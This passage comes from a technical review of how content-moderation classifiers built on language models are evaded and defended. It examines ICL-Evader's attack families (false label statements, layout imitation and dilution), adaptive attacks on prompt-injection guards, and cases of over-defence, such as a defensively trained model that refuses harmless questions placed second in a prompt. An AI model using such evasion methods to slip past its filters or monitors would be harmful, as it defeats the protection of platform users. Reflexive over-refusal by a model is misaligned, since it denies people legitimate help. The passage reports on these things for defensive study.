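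At this prevalence, even without evasion, removing every flagged post would take down more than eight harmless posts for each toxic one. To reach a precision of 90% with the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, less than one seventieth of its measured rate. A stricter threshold might achieve that, but it would probably lower recall, and the effect of the attack at that threshold is unknown.

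Low prevalence also helps attackers who want to cause false alarms, because it gives them many harmless posts to choose from. Getting the classifier to flag 1% of those posts would add about 915 false alarms, which is more than the number of toxic posts the classifier catches.

### Tests on posts from real platforms

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu and colleagues ran an in-context classifier on 100,000 texts from search results and 100,000 tweets. The classifier was Mistral with 32 demonstrations chosen for their similarity in meaning to each text. According to the body of the paper, its accuracy was 92.6% on a separate, curated test set that mixed the two sources and balanced the classes, although the abstract attributes this figure to the 200,000 samples. Precision on the test set was 91.1%, recall 93.5% and the false positive rate 8.3%. Two classifiers built for a single platform were less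 accurate on this set, at 73.3% and 83.4%.

The 200,000 samples had no labels, so Wu and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly selected predictions from each platform by hand. On tweets, recall was 92.4%, but precision was only 68.7%. On search results, the F1 score was 83.9%. They also inspected tweets that only one of two classifiers had flagged. Of the tweets flagged only by the in-context classifier, 61.8% were illicit or borderline, compared with 45.7% of those flagged only by the Twitter-specific one.

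If the false positive rate had stayed at 8.3% on Twitter, the precision formula implies that about 16% of the tweets were illicit, given the reported precision of 68.7%. Wang and colleagues, who built the Twitter collection, had found that only 2.7% to 4.8% of the tweets in their daily samples were illicit. At a prevalence of 4%, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.8% to produce the same precision. A rate that low is plausible, because the curated set probably contained many near misses, but Wu and colleagues don't give the counts needed to check it.

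The recall figure may also be very uncertain. At a prevalence of 4%, a random sample of 1,000 tweets would contain about 40 illicit ones. Catching 37 of them would give a recall of 92.5%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 97%.

#### How sampling changed the Mastodon result

Zhang and colleagues collected almost nine million Mastodon posts between December 2024 and February 2025, about 3.9 million of them unique posts in English. They drew 15,000 of these at random and ran a 48-shot Llama classifier on them, which flagged 2,384 as harmful and passed the other 12,616. They then drew 1,500 posts from each group, labelled all 3,000 by hand and found 1,202 harmful: 755 mainly negative, 259 toxic and 188 spam.

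The researchers labelled 63% of the posts that the classifier had flagged but only 12% of those it had passed. This provided enough harmful posts for a test, but it also raised the measured recall, because most of the classifier's misses were never labelled.

A rough correction is possible because the first classifier in their test used the same model and number of demonstrations as the classifier that sorted the posts. If both made the same decisions, the reported recall of 88.3% means that about 1,061 of the 1,202 harmful posts came from the flagged group and about 141 from the passed group. Scaling each group up to its original size gives the following estimates.

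| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the random sample | 2,384 | 12,616 |
| Posts labelled by hand | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful posts among those labelled | about 1,061 | about 141 |
| Estimated harmful posts in the random sample | about 1,686 | about 1,186 |

The estimated recall on ordinary Mastodon posts is 1,686 / (1,686 + 1,186), or about 59%. By the same calculation, the false positive rate falls from about 20% to 6%. Both estimates are approximate because the two runs may have used different demonstrations and the reported scores are not entirely consistent. Still, the classifier probably misses far more than the 12% of harmful posts that the published recall implies. Many of the missed posts may be merely negative, and few platforms would want to remove those.

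Neither study compared clean and altered versions of the same posts. Their results help estimate clean recall and false positive rates outside the laboratory, but do not show how much either would change under attack.

### What platforms and regulators publish

Global enforcement precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of the content it has acted on, according to its *Precision* (2025). The sample excludes content the platform left up, so it cannot be used to estimate misses.

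The same mistakes look much rarer as a share of everything people post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that would mean fewer than 200 million wrongful removals. Meta also tracks the absolute number of mistakes, which can rise even when precision is steady. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) lists adversarial attacks among the possible causes of such a rise. In late 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes.

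Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage is a share of the advertisements Meta eventually removed, not of all scam advertisements, so it does not measure recall. An advertisement that evaded the classifier and that nobody reported would not lower it.

Meta's prevalence figures are a better guide to misses, because they estimate how much of what people view breaks the rules. For nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, the figure fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to using language models to close gaps in enforcement. However, it had announced in March that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that later reports would reflect this. If the moderating and measuring models share weaknesses, both could miss the same disguised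 post, making the prevalence estimate too low.

#### Appeals and user reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These percentages are not estimates of the overall error rate, because people are probably more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong.

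Appeals can still set a minimum for the number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Meta employees, point out that each genuine reversal identifies at least one wrongful removal, regardless of who chose to appeal. In their example, a platform aims for an error rate of at most 3%, makes a million removals and later reverses 47,000 of them. If every reversal was a real admission of error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of the reversals were made for other reasons.

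User reports do the same for misses. Let D be the number of automated removals, W the number that the platform reverses as wrong, and C the number of posts that the system left up but the platform removed after a report. If all the reversals and corrections are genuine, it follows that

recall ≤ (D − W) / (D − W + C)

With the figures above and 100,000 confirmed reports, recall could be at most 90.5%. It could be far lower, because C excludes successfully disguised posts that nobody reports.

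European law also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the law does not define accuracy or require a target set in advance. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports in a new standard format from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on all eight, so ranking moderation systems by their reported figures would be risky.

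### How many posts people alter

None of these publications gives q, the share of harmful posts that people alter to evade a classifier. Without q, nobody can convert *ICL-Evader*'s recall drops into a number of extra toxic posts or illicit advertisements on a platform. Nobody can estimate q from collections of evasive posts, because they leave out unaltered harmful posts.

A platform could estimate q from a random sample of everything people submit, including posts it blocks. At a prevalence of 1%, it would need about 100,000 posts to find 1,000 harmful ones. If reviewers judged that 100 of those had been altered, the estimate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The platform could label fewer posts by sampling more heavily from those its classifier scores as suspicious and weighting the results, as in the Mastodon correction. It would still need to label many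 posts scored as safe, since successful evasions would be among them.

Reviewers would also have to tell deliberate alterations from slang, spelling mistakes and odd formatting, and some alterations might be invisible to them. The estimate would soon go out of date, because other people have a reason to copy an alteration that works.

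## Measuring whether a defence works

A defence should make a classifier catch more altered texts without making it worse on ordinary ones. To measure both effects, He and colleagues run the classifier on clean and altered texts, with and without the defence, and calculate

reduction in attack success = recall drop without the defence − recall drop with it

clean accuracy cost = clean accuracy without the defence − clean accuracy with it

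combined score = reduction − λ × cost

They set λ to 1, so a point of accuracy counts as much as a point of attack success, and they reject any defence that lowers accuracy by more than 5 points. In one of their tests, a defence cut the recall drop from 62.2 points to 4.6 and lowered clean accuracy from 90.4% to 88.0%. Subtracting the 2.4-point accuracy loss from the 57.6-point reduction in recall drop gives a score of 55.2.

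He and colleagues use "accuracy degradation" to mean the drop in clean accuracy that a defence causes, which is measured only on unaltered texts. Readers could easily mistake the term for the damage an attack does. A defence with an accuracy degradation of 2.4% leads to 24 more errors per 1,000 ordinary texts.

### What a point of accuracy is worth

Setting λ to 1 makes little sense for most platforms. Suppose people have altered 100 of the 1,000 toxic posts on the platform described earlier, which has 100,000 posts in total. One percentage point of recall on the altered posts is then one post, while one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 posts. An operator who valued the two equally, as λ = 1 implies, would accept almost 1,000 extra errors to catch one more altered post.

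The 5-point cap also allows larger changes in the false positive rate or recall. The toxicity test has 1,000 texts, half of them toxic, so the cap allows 50 more errors. If all 50 were false alarms, the false positive rate would rise from 7.6% to 17.6%. If all 50 were misses, clean recall would fall from 88.4% to 78.4%. He et al. do not report either rate for the defended classifiers, so a moderator cannot tell which kind of error a defence adds.

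How much a defence lowers accuracy on clean text can depend on the mix of texts in the test. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) studied BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both fine-tuned to detect toxicity. One of the paper's defences switches off the two internal components that contribute most to the success of an attack. On Jigsaw comments in their natural proportions, 7.9% of them toxic, this lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. When the mix was varied, the loss rose from 1.7 points with 10% toxic comments to 36.9 points with 90%.

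If π is the share of toxic texts, ΔR the recall lost and ΔF the rise in the false positive rate, then

cost = πΔR + (1 − π)ΔF

Solving this for the two mixes gives a ΔR of about 41 points and a ΔF of about −3. The defence therefore made RoBERTa miss far more unaltered toxic comments, which hardly affected accuracy when few comments were toxic. It also raised accuracy on altered comments from 0% to 73%, but most of the altered comments were harmless ones that the attack had made look toxic. A classifier that flags fewer comments will classify many of these correctly without getting better at catching evasion.

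### The three defences in ICL-Evader

He and colleagues tested three defences on the 32-shot Llama classifier, all of which change only the prompt:

- **Labelled examples:** some of the demonstrations are altered texts with their correct labels.
- **A written warning:** the prompt tells the model that the text may contain a manipulation.
- **Randomised markers:** random strings replace the readable markers that separate the parts of the prompt, to make the layout harder to imitate.

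The table shows the effect of labelled examples. The last three columns give the drop in recall, in percentage points, before and after adding the defence.

| Task | Clean accuracy | False label statements | Layout imitation | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.4% → 88.0% | 62.2 → 4.6 | 88.4 → 88.4 | 83.2 → 26.2 |
| Illicit promotion | 90.9% → 89.7% | 95.5 → 51.7 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 47.9 → 0.6 |
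| Sentiment | 94.6% → 92.5% | 95.3 → 5.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → −2.6 |

The examples made false label statements and dilution much less effective, although false label statements still removed more than half of the classifier's recall on illicit promotion. The examples did not help against layout imitation. He and colleagues explain that this manipulation works by obscuring where the demonstrations end and the post begins, and that adding demonstrations does not fix this. They also write that accuracy fell by less than 1.5% in all cases when a tenth of the demonstrations were altered, but their table shows drops of 2.4 points on toxicity and 2.1 on sentiment. Some of the table's results may come from prompts with a larger share of altered demonstrations.

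The written warning was much weaker. None of its nine versions affected sentiment, and none reduced layout imitation on any task where He and colleagues reported a result. The largest reduction was 39.4 points, against dilution on toxicity. Against false label statements, the reduction never exceeded 8.8 points. On illicit promotion, five of the nine versions lowered clean accuracy by more than 5 points, and the worst lowered it by 14.5.

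He and colleagues designed the randomised markers to counter layout imitation. Their introduction reports that this defence achieves a reduction of up to 99.1% on illicit promotion, but their detailed results show zero reduction for all six versions on all three tasks. Some versions do not lower scores on clean texts, but others lower them by up to 20 points on illicit promotion. The introduction also reports that labelled examples combined with a warning achieve a 97.2% reduction against false label statements on sentiment, while the detailed results give 100%. This discrepancy is minor, but the first one affects whether the randomised markers appear to work at all.

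### Whether a joint defence stops all three families

The abstract of *ICL-Evader* describes a joint defence that "effectively mitigates all attacks" while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. The table gives results in percentage points for every reported combination. A and B are two versions of the same combination.

| Task | Defences | Clean accuracy cost | Reduction: false label statements | Reduction: layout imitation | Reduction: dilution |
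|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Examples, warning | 3.8 | 61.6 | 0.8 | 63.6 |
| Toxicity | Examples, markers | 7.0 | 9.8 | 0 | 94.8 |
| Toxicity | All three, A | 11.6 | 57.2 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| Toxicity | All three, B | 4.2 | 53.4 | 0 | 94.8 |
| Illicit promotion | Examples, warning | 3.5 | 54.7 | 0 | 52.3 |
| Illicit promotion | Examples, markers | 19.9 | 63.3 | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| Illicit promotion | All three, A | 11.0 | 82.0 | 100 | 52.3 |
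| Illicit promotion | All three, B | 7.1 | 30.1 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Sentiment | Examples, warning | 5.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sentiment | Examples, markers | 0.0 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 45.1 |
| Sentiment | All three | 2.5 | 99.8 | 52.8 | 100 |

Combining all three defences on sentiment is the only approach that substantially weakens every family of manipulation and stays within the 5-point cap. Even with that combination, layout imitation lowers recall by 42.5 points. On toxicity, the one version that works against all three families loses 11.6 points. On illicit promotion, the options are a strong defence with a loss of 11.0 points and a weak one with a loss of 7.1.

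The abstract's claim therefore holds, at best, for one of the three tasks, the one least relevant to security. He and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations exceed the cap. But they also cite version B on toxicity as an example of strong robustness with an acceptable trade-off, although version B still misses every toxic text disguised by layout imitation.

The combined score does not prevent this kind of mistake, because He and colleagues do not specify how to apply it to several manipulations at once. If someone averaged the three reductions, version B would score 49.4 − 4.2 = 45.2, the highest of any toxicity defence within the cap. But its reduction for layout imitation is zero, and an attacker who knew about that manipulation would use it. The smallest of the three reductions is therefore a better guide to security than the average.

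### Reductions larger than the original loss

Dilution lowered recall on toxicity by 83.2 points, yet three of the joint defences reduced its success by 94.8. Subtracting one from the other gives −11.6, which means that diluting a toxic text made the defended classifier more likely to catch it. The implied recall is

recall on altered texts with the defence = clean recall − original drop + reduction

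| Task and manipulation | Clean recall | Original drop | Largest reduction | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, dilution | 88.4% | 83.2 | 94.8 | 100% |
| Illicit promotion, dilution | 95.7% | 47.9 | 52.3 | 100% |
| Illicit promotion, layout imitation | 95.7% | 95.7 | 100 | 100% |
| Sentiment, dilution | 95.3% | 95.3 | 100 | 100% |

This calculation uses the undefended classifier's clean recall throughout. He and colleagues do not state whether they measured clean recall again for each defence, but if they had, so many results probably would not have landed on 100%. All four combinations on illicit promotion also have the same maximum of 52.3 points.

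The undefended classifier missed about 58 of the 500 unaltered toxic comments. The defended one apparently catches all 58 when harmless text surrounds them. Adding harmless text gives no further evidence of toxicity, so the classifier must be reacting to something other than toxicity.

On toxicity, a general tendency to flag more texts might explain version A's perfect recall on diluted texts, but it is unlikely to explain version B's. Version A makes about 116 more errors on the 1,000 clean texts, and if all of them were false alarms, its false positive rate would be about 31%. Version B also has 100% recall on diluted texts, yet its false positive rate could be at most about 16% unless it also corrected some of the misses.

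A more likely explanation is that the classifier has learned to recognise the form of the alteration, though this is an inference that He and colleagues do not discuss. An evader has no reason to alter a harmless text, so the altered demonstrations in the prompt probably all belong to the target class. A model could then label them all correctly by detecting the alteration, regardless of the content. The swapped-label experiments described earlier showed that a model readily adopts whatever pattern 32 demonstrations contain.

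### The missing test: harmless texts in the same form

Clean accuracy cannot reveal this problem, because it is measured on unaltered texts. Researchers would have to alter harmless texts in the same way and count how many the classifier flags. Here are invented results for two defended classifiers.

| | Clean harmless texts flagged | Diluted toxic texts flagged | Diluted harmless texts flagged |
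|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 8% | 95% | 10% |
| Classifier 2 | 8% | 95% | 93% |

If Classifiers 1 and 2 also had the same clean recall, they would score equally well on ICL-Evader's measures, even though Classifier 1 can find a toxic passage among harmless ones and Classifier 2 flags nearly any text with that structure.

Classifier 2 might still be acceptable if harmless posts rarely had the attack's form. Ordinary users rarely imitate the layout of a classifier's prompt, so blocking posts that do might affect few harmless ones. Diluted texts look more like things people post, such as a digest of other people's reviews. If 2% of the 99,000 harmless posts in the platform example had this structure, Classifier 2's reaction to it would add about 1,700 false positives, which is more than the platform's 1,000 toxic posts.

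#### The same control in research on prompt injection

Researchers already run this kind of test on defences against prompt injection. *InjecGuard* (2024) uses the term "over-defence" for the tendency to label harmless sentences malicious when they contain words common in attacks, and provides a set of such sentences for testing.

The comparison has to use the same texts with and without the suspicious feature. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a commercial filter called LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. When the researchers removed those words from the 113 prompts, the filter still rejected 47.7%, so the words accounted for only about 11 points of the 49-point difference. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, removing the words lowered the rejection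 rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words accounted for most of its false rejections.

Li and colleagues also put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 with defensive training refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Without that training, the model refused 0.5% and 4%. Attacks often came at the end of prompts in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to reject text in that position regardless of its content. An in-context classifier could learn a similar rule from altered demonstrations.

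Classifiers can avoid false alarms on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. On InjecGuard's collection, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that IBM's Granite model wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, but two other models flagged none. A model that rarely flags anything would pass this test too, so researchers also have to report recall on altered harmful texts.

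### Attacks that the defence was not prepared for

A classifier that relies on the form of an alteration will miss harmful texts altered in other ways and flag harmless texts altered in the same way. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that AI agents trained to resist attacks let through attacks that lacked the familiar surface cues and refused harmless content that contained them.

He and colleagues drew the altered demonstrations from their training data and the test texts from separate data, so the classifier never saw a test text in advance. But they used the same three families of manipulation in both, so their results show how well the defence works on new texts, not on new kinds of alteration. They could test it on new kinds by leaving one family out of the demonstrations and measuring recall on that family, then repeating this for the other two.

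They also tested each defence with attack settings chosen for their strength against the undefended classifier, but an attacker facing the defended version might choose others. A fairer test would let the attacker search for settings again with the defence in place, then measure the result on held-out texts.

Letting attackers adapt to a defence has overturned many results in neighbouring fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks chosen for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that had almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*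 (2026) argues that people mistake resistance to the known attacks in a fixed benchmark for resistance to attackers. These rates come from chatbots and agents, so they do not predict how much adaptive attacks would degrade a defended moderation classifier.

#### Training on ordinary moderation data

In one test of a moderation defence, Jian and colleagues gave three small models extra training before exposing them to EvoHarmBench's adaptive attacker. Half of the 5,000 training posts were harmful, covering the same five kinds of violation as the benchmark.

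| Model | Attack success before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% | −3.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% | +1.9 points |

Success rates changed more in some categories than they did overall. Training lowered success on pornographic posts from 98.6% to 79.0% for Qwen3-4B, but raised it on spam from 72.3% to 84.4% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Jian and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of moderation decisions does little against people who keep revising their posts.

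However, the training may have been a poor match for the test. It taught the models to answer yes or no to one general question about risk, whereas the benchmark's prompts give a separate policy for each kind of violation and require a reason as well as a decision. There are also no results on unaltered posts, so the training may have failed to improve the models even on those, in which case the result provides little evidence about evasion in particular.

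#### Training on paraphrases

Training on altered texts is a more direct approach. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector that removes malicious instructions from documents before an AI agent reads them. They had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences in the training data, without any feedback from the detector. During training, they minimised

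total loss = α × loss on texts with paraphrased attacks + (1 − α) × loss on the original texts

where the loss measures how wrong the detector's predictions are. Increasing α puts more weight on the paraphrases.

Liu and colleagues then tested the detector against an attacker who could query the defended agent and optimise each attack, which is much stronger than the paraphrasing used in training. On a standard set of agent tasks, the detector trained without paraphrases held attack success to 0.0% for fixed attacks and 8.0% for adaptive ones. Adding paraphrases to the training data could bring adaptive success down to 0%, with a modest drop in the number of tasks the agent completed. This is better evidence of robustness than ICL-Evader provides, because the test attacks differed from those in the training data.

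Training on paraphrases made the agent much safer on banking tasks, with almost no loss of usefulness. On tasks involving the software platform GitHub, it made the agent much less useful and only slightly safer. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing α separately for each setting.

Their comparison of existing defences also shows why researchers should report results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. One detector, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack but let 26.7% of adaptive ones succeed. Against another, PromptLocate, 43.8% of fixed attacks succeeded but only 21.0% of adaptive ones did. An attacker could use whichever kind worked better, so security depends on the higher of the two rates.

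Furniturewala and Zubiaga's results suggest that training on altered texts can also help toxicity classifiers, though the effect on unaltered texts again varies widely. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, it raised accuracy on altered texts from almost zero to 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, with no loss on unaltered texts. On Jigsaw, it brought similar gains but lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Only 7.9% of those unaltered comments were toxic, so missing all of them would have lowered accuracy by at most 7.9 points. At least 3 points of RoBERTa's loss must therefore have come from new false alarms.
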